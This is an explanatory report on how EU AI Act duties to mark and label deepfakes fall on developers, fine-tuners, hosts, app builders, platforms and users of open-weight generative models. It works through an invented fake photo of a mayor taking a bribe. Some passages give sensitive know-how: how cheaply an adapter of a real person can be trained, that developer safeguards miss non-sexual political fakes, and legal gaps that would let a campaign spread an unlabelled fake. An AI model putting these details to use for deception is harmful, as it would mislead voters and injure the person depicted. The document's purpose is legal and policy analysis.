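# Who counts as the deployer when open-weight models generate deceptive media

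## How does an open-weight model come to produce deceptive media, and who takes part?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The image generator Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, made such models popular, and people have since used them to make deepfakes. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles real people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Union, the United States, China, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom all have rules on who must disclose that such media was made with AI, or who must stop it. These rules must specify who is responsible, but several parties contribute to a single fake made with an open-weight model, and they may never have been in contact.

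### Weights, and what a developer gives up by publishing them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs come out right. The University of Virginia's *Image generation guide* (2026) explains that most image generators start from random noise and remove some of it at each step, guided by a text description, until a picture emerges. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, an image model that the German company released in November 2025, has 32 billion weights, and the sample script on its download page runs fifty steps to make one picture. The weights are files, and anyone who has them and a good enough graphics card can make pictures without asking the developer, meaning the party that trained and released the original weights.

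A developer can instead keep the weights on its own computers. Users then send requests through a web page or an API, a channel through which other programs can call the model, and receive only the finished picture. The developer can watch usage, cap it, cut off an account, repair a safeguard or shut the model down. If it releases the weights, it loses all of these controls over each downloaded copy, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). It also can't take the release back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists quick and irreversible spread among the basic difficulties of open weights, along with the lack of any way to monitor the copies centrally.

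Many developers offer their models both as downloads and through hosted services. Black Forest Labs (2025) announced FLUX.2 [dev] as a download for home use and listed seven other firms, including Cloudflare and Replicate, that run it on their own machines for paying customers. The company offers its stronger FLUX.2 Pro through its own API, which attaches signed data to each picture recording the picture's origin. For the downloadable version, the company publishes code that includes what it calls an example of a pixel watermark. The same page also has a short script, written for a different software library, with no marking step of its own.

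A developer can keep some influence after release. Black Forest Labs' licence requires users of the open version to run filters or review outputs by hand, and allows the company to check at random that they do. The company also sends takedown requests to sites that misuse its models. But it can only check on "known deployers", who are unlikely to include a person working alone at home.

### The models people use in 2026

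Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, displays monthly download counts. In August 2026 it listed Alibaba's image model Z-Image-Turbo at 962,000. Older models are still widely downloaded. In April, techfordev, a site that copies these counts, listed Stable Diffusion XL at 2 million and the still older Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 1.5 million. Among speech models, Kokoro-82M had 11.2 million downloads and Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS had 2.64 million. For video, the counts that one Hugging Face user gathered in June (Quantum01, in *Video*) put LTX-2.3 at 1.43 million.

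These figures are only a rough guide to how much the models are used, and a worse guide to misuse, because they leave out copies on other sites and everything that happens after a download. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) looks more closely at misuse. It studied sexual fakes on the message board 4chan and found that the Stable Diffusion family accounted for 42.4% of the images and Alibaba's Wan for 66.5% of the videos. The study covers one forum and one kind of fake, but it shows that the models behind the abuse are ordinary, popular ones.

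Licences vary more than the word "open" suggests. Some developers use Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell what it covers, while others write their own terms. The table draws on two guides by companies that sell video tools, invideo's *Open Source Image Models* (2026) and Magic Hour's *LTX-2.3 vs Wan 2.2*, and on the European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry and the developers' own pages.

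| Model | Makes | Developer | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image, Z-Image-Turbo | images | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image (releases up to December 2025) | images | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX.2 klein-4B | images | Black Forest Labs | Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | images | Black Forest Labs | non-commercial; businesses need a separate licence |
| Wan 2.2 | video | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 |
| LTX-2.3, LTX-2.5 | video with sound | Lightricks | own licence; paid from $10 million in annual revenue |
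| HunyuanVideo | video | Tencent | own licence, with restrictions on some uses |

A licence binds whoever accepts it and gives the developer grounds to complain, but it doesn't affect whether the files run. This report therefore counts all of these models as open-weight, whatever their licence terms.

### A model is not yet a system

An open-weight model can't produce a picture until somebody adds a way to type in a request and get the result back. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 academic papers, chosen from 896, and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They often found the definitions in the official documents ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly on where a model ends and a system begins. For present-day neural networks, they propose defining the model as the trained parameters plus the architecture, which is the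 exact specification of how to compute with them, and the system as one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that joins the parts. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, makes the same distinction. A model becomes a system only with "further components, such as for example a user interface".

Responsibility can depend on who added the components that led to the output. Sun and colleagues describe the Chinese case of AlienChat, a chat application whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court held the developers at fault, and not the maker of the underlying model, because it found that components added at the system level had elicited the obscene replies.

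The EU's disclosure duties likewise apply to systems. Article 50 of the AI Act, which contains these duties, does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, but it does cover systems built on them. A developer who publishes only model weights may therefore have different duties from one who publishes a working image generator.

Most real releases fall somewhere between the two, because developers usually publish some code with the weights. The definitions differ on whether this code is part of the model. Sun and colleagues propose a test under which code that stamps a watermark on a finished picture is outside the model, because the model can compute without it. The French consultancy inno3, in its guide to the Act, *Open Source and AI*, infers from the law that a model also includes the inference code, the program that runs it. The difference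 matters for watermarking because in a release like FLUX.2 [dev] the inference code adds the mark, and a user can run the weights with other code.

### From release to post: the mayor and the bribe

The example used throughout is invented. A developer releases an image model, with code that adds a watermark to every picture. A fine-tuner uploads a small add-on file trained on photographs of a town's mayor. A hosting site stores both the model and the add-on. An app builder combines them in an app with a simple text box. A user types a request, gets a realistic picture of the mayor accepting an envelope of cash, and posts it on a social platform a week before an election.

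The developer has the most influence before release, when it picks the training data and decides which requests the model should resist. Black Forest Labs filtered sexual material out of its training data, trained the model further to resist requests for it, and commissioned outside tests, the last of which used about 2,800 prompts. The tests focused on child abuse imagery and sexual images of people who had not consented. The filters the company supplies look for sexual and copyright-infringing content. A non-sexual fake, such as an image of a mayor with an envelope, would probably get past all of these safeguards.

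Fine-tuning means training released weights further on new examples. Fine-tuning the whole model takes a lot of computation, so most people train an adapter instead, usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The weights of one layer form a table of numbers, W. Full fine-tuning changes every entry of W. A LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two much thinner tables, B and A, so that the adapted layer computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, the adapter holds about 131,000 for that layer, under one percent as many. The adapter is quick to train, and its small file is easy to share. It is also useless without the base model, so the fine-tuner's work and the developer's are combined only on the machine that runs them. Sun and colleagues class an adapter as part of the model for this reason.

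Making the mayor's adapter could take as few as 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and around 15 minutes, according to uploaders and online tutorials cited in *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025). Almost any elected official has 20 photographs online. The subject need not be famous, as Hawkins and colleagues found an adapter depicting someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Users who lack the skill can commission an adapter from someone else. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined the "bounties" that users post on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and found that most of them asked for LoRAs. The file remains usable after the paid request is filled.

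The fine-tuner chooses the photographs, writes the description, and can later delete the upload. But the fine-tuner can't control what users show the mayor doing, or the copies they have already downloaded.

Fine-tuning may be becoming less necessary. Black Forest Labs advertises that FLUX.2 [dev] can reproduce a person from reference pictures without extra training, and *From Celebrities to Anyone* found the same shift in video, where a user can animate a single photograph directly. If the mayor's fake were made this way, there would be no fine-tuner, and a rule aimed at fine-tuners would apply to no one.

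The host comes next. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models at the end of 2025. Hawkins and colleagues counted over 34,000 files on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with nearly 15 million downloads in total. Some hosts only store files, while others also run models so that visitors can generate pictures in a browser without downloading anything. KDnuggets' *Best Free Image Generators on Hugging Face Right Now!* (2026) recommends this route to beginners. A host can delete a listing, ban an uploader, or make visitors accept terms first, as Hugging Face does for FLUX.2 [dev]. A host that only stores files does not see what people make with them, and deleting a file does not remove copies people have already downloaded.

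The app builder turns the parts into something an ordinary person can use. Hugging Face reports that its users increasingly make their own applications, fine-tunes and adapters instead of only using finished models. If the app runs on the builder's servers, the builder has much the same powers as a developer who never released the weights. It can refuse prompts that name the mayor, mark every picture, keep records and close accounts, but it loses control of a picture once the user saves it.

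Writers on AI often call this party the "deployer". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), for instance, uses the word for whoever adapts a trained model to a particular use. Under the EU AI Act, the deployer is instead whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The Act's "provider" is, roughly, whoever develops a system and offers it under their own name. An app builder can therefore be a deployer in the first sense and a provider under the Act.

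The last participant is the platform, which receives an image file and knows which account posted it. It can add a notice, reduce the picture's reach or delete it. It cannot tell which model or adapter made the picture unless some trace has survived in the file. Neither the mayor nor the voters who see the post had any part in making it.

No one in this chain sees all of it. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, developers know their model's weaknesses but not how others will use it. This is a reason to divide the duties, but dividing them does not guarantee that someone holds each one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), written to guide developers, does not settle who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harm after release.

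### Four variants of the case

In most legal systems, who counts as the deployer depends on whether the user makes the picture in the app or on their own computer, using the same files and a free program to run them. It also depends on whether the user is a private person with a grudge or a paid consultant for a rival campaign.

| | Private person | Paid campaign consultant |
|---|---|---|
| **Through the app** | The app builder can mark, filter and log. The user acts for personal reasons. | The app builder can mark, filter and log. The user acts in the course of business. |
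| **On a home computer** | No service stands between the files and the user, who acts for personal reasons. | No service stands between the files and the user, who acts in the course of business. |

A hobbyist can run a model at home. According to invideo, Z-Image runs on a consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, and Thunder Compute's *The Best Open-Source AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) lists 8 gigabytes for the smallest version of Wan 2.2. A person who chooses a base model, loads the mayor's adapter and connects both to an interface does what the app builder did in the other variants, and one who also trains the adapter is the fine-tuner too. Whether the law treats that person as all of these parties or none of them is a separate question.

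### Marking, labelling and prevention

Laws on deceptive media impose three kinds of duty, and they often place them on different parties.

Marking means adding a machine-readable signal to the output to show that AI made it. Software can detect the signal, but a person looking at the picture usually cannot. In the mayor's case, the developer's code adds such a mark if the user runs that code.

Labelling means a notice that people can perceive, such as the words "AI-generated" across the mayor's picture or beside it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) interpret the EU rules on marking and labelling, which have applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) lists the marking of AI content and the labelling of deepfakes as separate subjects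 within the guidelines. If an app marked every picture but the consultant posted one without a notice, voters would not be told it was AI-generated unless the platform read the mark and displayed something based on it.

Prevention means stopping the fake from being made or from spreading. Disclosure is not a substitute, because a sexual image of a real person is harmful even when labelled "AI-generated". For the mayor's picture, prevention could mean a host that refuses adapters of real people without their consent, an app that blocks the mayor's name, or a platform that takes the post down. If the user runs the model on their own computer, the app's block no longer applies. The host's refusal then helps only if it comes before the user downloads the adapter, and the platform can act only after the picture is public.

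## Who is the provider and who is the deployer under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act requires the provider of an AI system to mark the system's output and the deployer to label deepfakes. One person can hold both roles, and some people who make deepfakes hold neither. In the mayor's case, who holds each role depends on who put the working system together and why the user made the picture.

### What the definitions require

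Article 3 of the Act defines both "provider" and "deployer". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026 (*Article 3*). A provider is any person, company, public authority or other body that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and then places it on the market or puts it into service "under its own name ...", whether or not anyone pays. A party that only develops a system, or only supplies one, is therefore not a provider.

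Under the Act, placing a system on the market means being the first to supply it in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the supply is free. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, either for first use directly to a deployer or "for own use". The second definition does not mention commerce, so a company that builds an image generator for its own staff can be a provider even if it never supplies the generator to anyone else.

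The definition of a deployer depends on who uses the system "under its authority", and it has nothing to do with building or supplying.

The duties are in Article 50, and the European Commission's *Article 50* has the official text. Under Article 50(2), the provider of a system that generates images, audio, video or text must ensure that the output carries a machine-readable mark and can be detected as AI-made. The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking costs and the state of the art into account. The duty applies whether or not the output is deceptive, but it does not cover systems that only assist with standard editing or that do not substantially alter the user's material.

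Under Article 50(4), the deployer of a system that makes a deepfake must disclose that the content is AI-generated or manipulated. Article 50(5) requires the notice to be clear and to come no later than the viewer's first exposure. Evidently satirical or artistic works need only a lighter disclosure that does not spoil the work. Developers, hosts and platforms have duties under Article 50 only if they meet the definition of provider or deployer.

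The European Commission explains how it reads these provisions in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July 2026. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the law firm William Fry, writing about the draft in *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* (2026), expected national authorities and the Commission's AI Office to follow them closely and to have to justify any departure. The Guidelines are therefore good evidence of how officials would treat the mayor's picture, though a court could later disagree.

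The Commission interprets the Act as requiring providers both to mark generated pictures and to give others a means of reading the marks. A deployer cannot use the provider's mark as its own label, because a viewer would need software to find it.

The mayor's picture is a deepfake by the Commission's criteria because it closely resembles a real person, shows something that could have happened, and would falsely appear authentic. The person posting it does not have to intend to deceive anyone. The Commission even counts realistic pictures of people who merely could exist, which stretches the Act's phrase "existing persons". The consultant could not easily claim the lighter rule for satire. The Commission's example of satire is an image of a politician in a scene "clearly meant to criticise in a humorous manner" that politician's decisions. The mayor's picture shows a bribe photorealistically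 and without humour, so it needs a full label.

### Authority over a system

The Commission understands authority as responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, including its outputs. Authority does not require technical control. If a consultant uses an app built and hosted by someone else to generate a picture of the mayor taking a bribe, the consultant has authority over that use because the consultant decides what the picture is for. The app builder controls the machines but did not choose to depict the bribe, so it is not the deployer for this picture.

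When employees use an AI system on their organisation's instructions, the organisation is the deployer and the employees are not. The organisation is also the deployer when a freelancer uses the system on its behalf and under its control. But a company that commissions an advertisement and takes no decisions about whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer.

These rules determine whether the rival campaign or its consultant must label the picture. If the campaign tells the consultant to generate a picture of the mayor taking a bribe and supervises the work, the campaign is the deployer. If it asks for attack material and leaves the method to the consultant, then the consultant, or the consultant's firm, is the deployer. A campaign manager who wants to avoid the duty therefore has a reason not to ask how the consultant makes the pictures.

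Working from outside the EU would not help the consultant much. Article 2(1), as set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers providers and deployers in other countries when people use the system's output in the Union. For deployers, the European Commission limits this to those who foresee that use, and it treats posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet as enough to meet that condition. The Commission is more lenient with foreign providers that do not offer their systems in the EU. Use there that is "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" should not by itself bring them under the Act. An American app builder that blocks European visitors might therefore have no obligations under the Act if the consultant gets around the block, but the consultant would still have to label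 the picture.

### Private persons who post deepfakes

Two provisions exempt private individuals from labelling. Article 3(4) excludes personal, non-professional users from the definition of deployer, and Article 2(10) exempts natural persons from deployer obligations when they use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity".

The Commission treats an activity as professional if the person regularly gains an economic benefit from it, or is otherwise engaged in a business, trade, occupation or freelance work. Its examples of personal use, in paragraph 19 of the Guidelines, include a person who makes deepfakes of their own household and a person who, in a personal capacity, makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media. The Commission repeats the social media example in its answers to common questions, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and states that such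 use is outside the Act.

A person with a grudge can therefore post the mayor's picture a week before the election without having to label it. The size of the audience, the realism of the picture and the harm to the mayor do not affect the result. But if the person's account regularly earns advertising income from posts like this one, the activity is professional and the person is a deployer.

There is an argument for a stricter reading, because the Commission writes that a person must act in a capacity that is both personal and non-professional. Some unpaid activity is hard to call personal, such as a party activist's effort to swing a local election. If the activist works on behalf of an organisation that is itself a professional deployer, the use comes under that organisation's duties. The case is harder if the activist acts alone, but a court that stressed the word "purely" could decide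 that publishing a fake to influence voters is a public act, and that the activist must label it.

The case for the Commission's reading is partly practical. Without the exclusion, people would have to label every joke video they make of their friends. An authority also seems unlikely to pursue someone for conduct that the Commission has listed as exempt. But the Commission could have limited the exclusion to small or private audiences, and it did not.

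The exclusion affects only deployers' obligations. In the Commission's example, a family that puts deepfakes on its Christmas card does not have to label them, but the provider of the system must still mark them. Other laws continue to apply, including national rules that protect a person's image.

### Platforms and others who pass the picture on

A platform that only distributes other people's content is not a deployer, because it has no authority over the use of AI to create that content. The European Commission says the same of hosting services and broadcasters. It "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect AI content, but Article 50 does not require them to.

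The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent markings on deceptive images, audio and video among the measures they may adopt, whether or not the media was made with AI. A machine-readable mark from the app builder would help a platform find the mayor's picture, and the platform could then show voters a notice. This is the main way a mark could inform voters when the person who posts the picture has no duty to label it.

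A platform that offers its own image generator may be that system's provider under the AI Act, and a platform that uses AI to make its own advertisements is a deployer. Adding a label to a user's post, or giving users a tool to label their own posts, does not make the platform a deployer. A consultant may use such a tool but remains responsible for the label.

The rule on distributors also covers people. Suppose the person with a grudge makes the fake, and the rival campaign finds it online and shares it with thousands of voters. The campaign is acting professionally, but on the Commission's account it is not a deployer, because it did not decide to use AI and had no control over how the picture was made. It is only "encouraged" to inform its audience. The person who made the picture is exempt as a private user. So a professional campaign can spread an unlabelled deepfake without anyone breaking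 Article 50(4), provided it did not ask for the picture.

### Open-source licences and bare models

The Act's exemption for open-source AI does not cover image generators. Article 2(12) takes AI systems released under free and open-source licences outside the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under the prohibitions in Article 5, or fall under Article 50, which covers systems that generate images. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's note, calls the exception surprisingly limited. Participants at EOLE, a 2024 event on open-source law, found it uncertain what counts as a "free and open-source AI system". That uncertainty matters in other parts of the Act but not for marking and labelling, since those duties apply to open and closed systems alike.

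Developers of open-weight models fall outside Article 50 because a model alone is not an AI system. In paragraph 24 of the Guidelines, the European Commission places free and open-source components outside the article, including models, software and tools that others integrate into AI systems. It also excludes general-purpose and other generative models, whatever their licence. It encourages developers of these models to build marking into them, partly to make compliance easier for those who build systems on top.

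The developer in the mayor's case can therefore publish weights that produce unmarked pictures without breaching Article 50. If it also runs the model on a website under its own name, it is the provider of that service and must mark every picture made there. It does not have to mark pictures that other people make with downloaded copies.

Releases that include code are harder to classify. The Commission's exemption covers components that do not constitute, "in part or in whole", an AI system. The more sensible reading is that a developer cannot publish a nearly finished image generator and call it a component. A literal reading would leave nothing exempt, because every component is part of a system once someone uses it. Recital 97, which gives a user interface as an example, suggests testing whether a person who downloads the release can type in a request and get a picture without adding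 anything.

FLUX.2 [dev], which Black Forest Labs publishes with its watermarking code, is a borderline case. If this code amounts to an interface, the company has placed a system on the market and the watermark is part of its legal duty, but if the code is only a component, the watermark is voluntary. The Commission's examples of providers are companies and public bodies with finished applications, so they offer little help here.

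### The app builder

The app builder in the mayor's case offers its combination of model, adapter and text box to the public under its own name. The Commission's first example of a provider is a company that does this with an image generator, whether or not it charges. The law firm Freshfields describes the same division in its summary of the Commission's separate guidelines on general-purpose models. The party that first supplies a model to someone who builds it into a system is the provider of the model, and the builder is the provider of the system.

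It is harder to tell who the provider is when a company wraps an existing product. In Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice* (2026), Oliver Belitz of the law firm Bird & Bird argues that the answer depends on whether the company has developed a distinct system. The clearest case where it has not is when it only passes requests through a thin interface to a finished service, such as a chatbot or an API that returns finished output. Belitz writes that an interface is not an AI system, "since it infers nothing". The company is then a deployer, and the duty to mark stays with the firm behind the service. At the other extreme, a company that builds a workflow with its own purpose, safeguards and access to internal documents, and calls a model as one step, is probably a provider, even if only its own staff use the result. Belitz adds that most cases fall between these two, and that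 even a fairly thin build can make a company a provider.

The argument that a thin interface creates no new system is much weaker for an app built on open weights. When an app builder puts a thin interface on another firm's hosted service, that firm has already made a working system and can bear the duty if the app builder does not. When the app builder runs downloaded weights itself, there may be no finished system underneath. The developer supplied a model and the fine-tuner supplied an adapter. The app builder combined them with a text box and a server to make a usable system that performs inference, which the interface alone does not.

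The European Commission allows an app builder to use a mark supplied by someone further up the chain, as long as the mark meets the legal standard. The app builder remains responsible, however, and Belitz concludes that it must check the upstream mark through documentation and its own tests. With a model like FLUX.2 [dev], if the watermark comes from the developer's code, an app builder who runs the weights with other code has no upstream mark to use, even though the model's documentation mentions one.

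An image app can mark its output itself. Belitz points out that adding signed data to each file is ordinary programming work, and that specialist firms sell watermarking that works on finished images, audio and video. Text is much harder to mark. The Commission judges technical feasibility by the available technology, not a particular provider's resources, although the cost of a measure still counts. A one-person firm running an app that generates pictures of a mayor could not use its size as an excuse for leaving them unmarked.

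The app builder must also give people a way to check for the mark. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking rules. A voluntary Code of Practice gives providers one recognised way to show that they comply.

Article 50 does not require the app builder to refuse the request. The July 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026), add a ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, but the ban does not cover a picture of a mayor with an envelope.

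### How the duties fall in the four variants

The table shows how these rules apply to a fake posted in an EU country after 2 August 2026, assuming that the app is commercial and that the person at home combined the model, the adapter and a free interface program.

| | Private person | Paid campaign consultant |
|---|---|---|
| **Through the app** | The app builder must mark the picture. Nobody must label it. | The app builder must mark the picture. The consultant must label it, or the campaign must if it controls the work. |
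| **On a home computer** | Nobody must label the picture. Somebody must mark it only if the user or the maker of the interface program counts as a provider, and both points are unsettled. | The consultant must label the picture, or the campaign must if it controls the work. The consultant probably must mark it too, as provider of a system for own use. |

The consultant's position is the clearest of the four. The consultant must label the output whether they use the app or a home computer, because the deployer's duty depends on use, not on who built the system. Running the model privately avoids only the app builder's mark.

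The marking duty probably applies in the consultant's home variant because the Commission gives a similar example, in which a company that develops a generative system in-house and uses it to make deepfakes is both provider and deployer, and must both mark and label. The consultant could reply that loading two files into someone else's program is not development, but this would be harder to argue if the consultant had trained the mayor's adapter for the job.

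When a private person makes the picture with the app, voters get no notice, but the picture should at least carry a mark that a platform can read. If the same person runs the model at home, there may be neither a notice nor a mark. Whether anyone has a duty in that case depends on two questions that neither the Act nor the Guidelines clearly answer.

### Does a person who assembles a system at home become its provider?

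The argument that such a person is a provider starts with the Act's wording. Article 3(3) covers natural persons as well as companies, whether or not there is payment. Putting a system into service includes supply "for own use" and does not require a commercial activity. A model alone is not a system, and the person has added the parts that make it one. Article 2(10) exempts personal use only from the obligations of deployers, and the European Commission stresses that the obligations of providers still apply when the use is personal. Treating the person as a provider would also serve the purpose of the marking rule, since a mark is most useful when nobody has to add a visible label.

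Other parts of the same definitions weigh against treating a home user as a provider. A provider must develop the system, and on Belitz's approach development is decisive. Choosing a model and an adapter from a menu looks more like using software than developing it. A provider must also act under its own name or trademark, and a person who runs a program alone at home does not normally put a name on it. Finally, the system must go into service for its "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines by what the provider states in instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and people do not write instructions or sales material for themselves.

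Treating a private person as a provider would also have odd consequences. A private person has no duty to write "AI-generated" under the picture, which takes a few seconds. As a provider, the same person would have to add a robust machine-readable mark and supply a means of detecting it, which is far more work. The legislator is unlikely to have meant to excuse private persons from the easy duty and impose the difficult one. The Commission's examples of own use support this view, because they name only companies and other organisations.

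Those who favour the first reading can answer some of these objections. The Act does not require a provider to be an organisation, and a person who trains an adapter, chooses the settings and connects the parts has done real development work. The burdens differ because the legislator wrote a personal-use exclusion for deployers and none for providers. But on balance, the second reading seems better for a private person who combines ready-made parts, because it fits the requirements of a name and an intended purpose, which the first reading has to treat as formalities. The case is less clear for someone who also trains the adapter.

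The first reading would help the voters less than it seems. The private person would have to mark the picture but would still have no duty to label it, so the voters would learn that it was fake only if the platform, or somebody else, looked for the mark. The person would also be responsible for making their own software add the mark, and could leave it out.

### Are the makers of free interface software providers?

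When someone runs a model at home, the other candidate is whoever made the program that loads the weights and shows the text box. Many such programs are free and work with any model the user chooses.

Makers of these programs can argue, as Belitz does, that an interface without a model infers nothing and so is not an AI system. It would then be one of the open-source components that the Commission places outside Article 50. The makers also do not choose the model. If a program can load hundreds of different models, its maker has no single kind of output to test. The maker of a general tool also has no more to do with the mayor's picture than the maker of the operating system does.

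The opposing argument is that these programs provide most of what turns a model into a system. They run the weights, provide the text box and save the picture, and the saving step is a natural place to add a mark. Some programs could also come with a model or download one when the user first opens them. The maker would then have supplied everything a user needs to type a request and get a picture, so it would be difficult to describe the package as a mere component. The open-source licence would not exempt it, because Article 2(12) does not exempt systems that fall under Article 50.

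Even a complete package must reach users in one of the two ways the definition recognises. Placing on the market requires a commercial activity, though the French consultancy inno3 notes that free supply counts if it is part of one. A company that gives away the program to attract customers to a paid service is therefore probably a provider. A group of volunteers with no income from the program has a good argument that it never placed anything on the market.

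The volunteers might instead have put the system into service, which does not require commercial activity but does require supplying the system for first use directly to a deployer, or for their own use. Only the consultant is a deployer, so if the definition applies as written, the same free download could make the volunteers providers when a consultant uses it but not when a private person does. The volunteers cannot know which of the two is downloading it. The same difficulty arises for a hobbyist who runs a free image app with no commercial purpose and whose visitors are all private persons. Without the table's assumption that the app is commercial, even the app variant might therefore have nobody who must mark the picture.

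The strongest candidates for provider status are companies that distribute a program with a model already in it. The weakest is a volunteer project that publishes only an interface. A program that installs a model when the user clicks a button falls in between, and its status could depend on who chose the model.

If the maker of the program supplied a complete system, the private person at home only used it, and the maker should have marked the picture. If the maker supplied a component, the private person completed the system. But if the reasons for not treating that person as a provider also hold, the picture of the mayor comes from a working AI system with no provider, and Article 50(2) binds nobody.

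## When does fine-tuning make someone a provider?

Under the EU AI Act, fine-tuning can make someone the provider of a modified general-purpose AI model or of a new AI system. Whether they provide a modified model depends mainly on how much computation the fine-tuning took, and the resulting duties concern documents about the model. Someone who offers or uses a working system under their own name provides a new system, and must mark its output if it generates images. A hobbyist who uploads the mayor's adapter is neither kind of provider, but a company that trains the same adapter into its own product can be the provider of a system.

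### Which models count as general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems. Because developers cannot easily test a model against that definition, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical indication. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

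The Commission chose this threshold because it is typical of the computation needed to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. One of its reference models is an image generator of that size, trained for 200,000 GPU-hours. The Commission assumed that each GPU could perform 300 trillion operations per second and ran at half that speed on average, which gives a total of about 1.1 × 10²³ operations. FLUX.2 [dev] has 32 times as many weights, so it is probably well above the threshold.

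The Commission's draft proposed a threshold of 10²² and a legal presumption that developers would have to rebut, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final guidelines raised the threshold to 10²³ and treat it only as an indication. Even so, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the new threshold when the guidelines appeared.

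A model above the computation threshold can still fall outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model if it performs only a narrow set of tasks. The European Commission gives the example of a model that only turns text into speech. If the fake were a recording of the mayor agreeing to a bribe, the developer of that model would probably have no duties under the rules for general-purpose models. The provider of an app built on it would still have to mark the recording as AI-generated.

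### What the provider of a general-purpose model must do

Article 53(1) gives the provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and supply it to the authorities on request;
- give information to firms that want to build the model into their systems;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

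Article 54 also requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative there. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

None of these duties requires anyone to mark or label a picture. If the fine-tuner in the mayor's case became the provider of a modified model, they would have to document the adapter, but the picture could still circulate unmarked.

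A person can also fall outside the model rules regardless of how much computation they used, because a provider of a model, like a provider of a system, must supply it in the course of a commercial activity, even if for free. The European Commission treats uploading a model to a public repository as one way of placing it on the market, and regards the uploader, not the repository, as the provider. But a hobbyist who shares an adapter without any commercial purpose has a good argument that no commercial activity took place.

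### The one-third threshold

Recital 97 of the Act mentions that people can modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", but the Act does not specify when the person doing so becomes a provider. The European Commission considers them a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original model's training. This test does not apply to the original developer, because the Commission treats a model that its own developer trains further as the same model.

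Suppose the base model took 10²⁴ operations to train. A third of that is about 3.3 × 10²³, and an adapter that took 10¹⁶ operations would fall short of it by a factor of about 33 million.

A more generous estimate makes little difference. If the mayor's adapter takes 15 minutes to train on one card, and that card performs as well as the ones in the Commission's example, the training takes 900 seconds × 150 trillion operations per second, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. The threshold is still around 2.5 million times higher, and the card would have to run for about 70 years to reach it.

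Fine-tuners often do not know how much computation the original training took. If they cannot be expected to know it and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, a category for the most advanced models.

| What the fine-tuner knows about the base model | Line for the modification | Shortfall of an adapter costing 10¹⁶ operations |
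|---|---|---|
| It took 10²⁴ operations to train | 3.3 × 10²³ | 33 million times |
| Training figure unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 3.3 million times |
| Training figure unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 330 million times |

The fallback can be stricter than the ordinary rule. For the 10²⁴ model, the threshold is ten times lower for a fine-tuner who does not know the model's training compute than for one who does.

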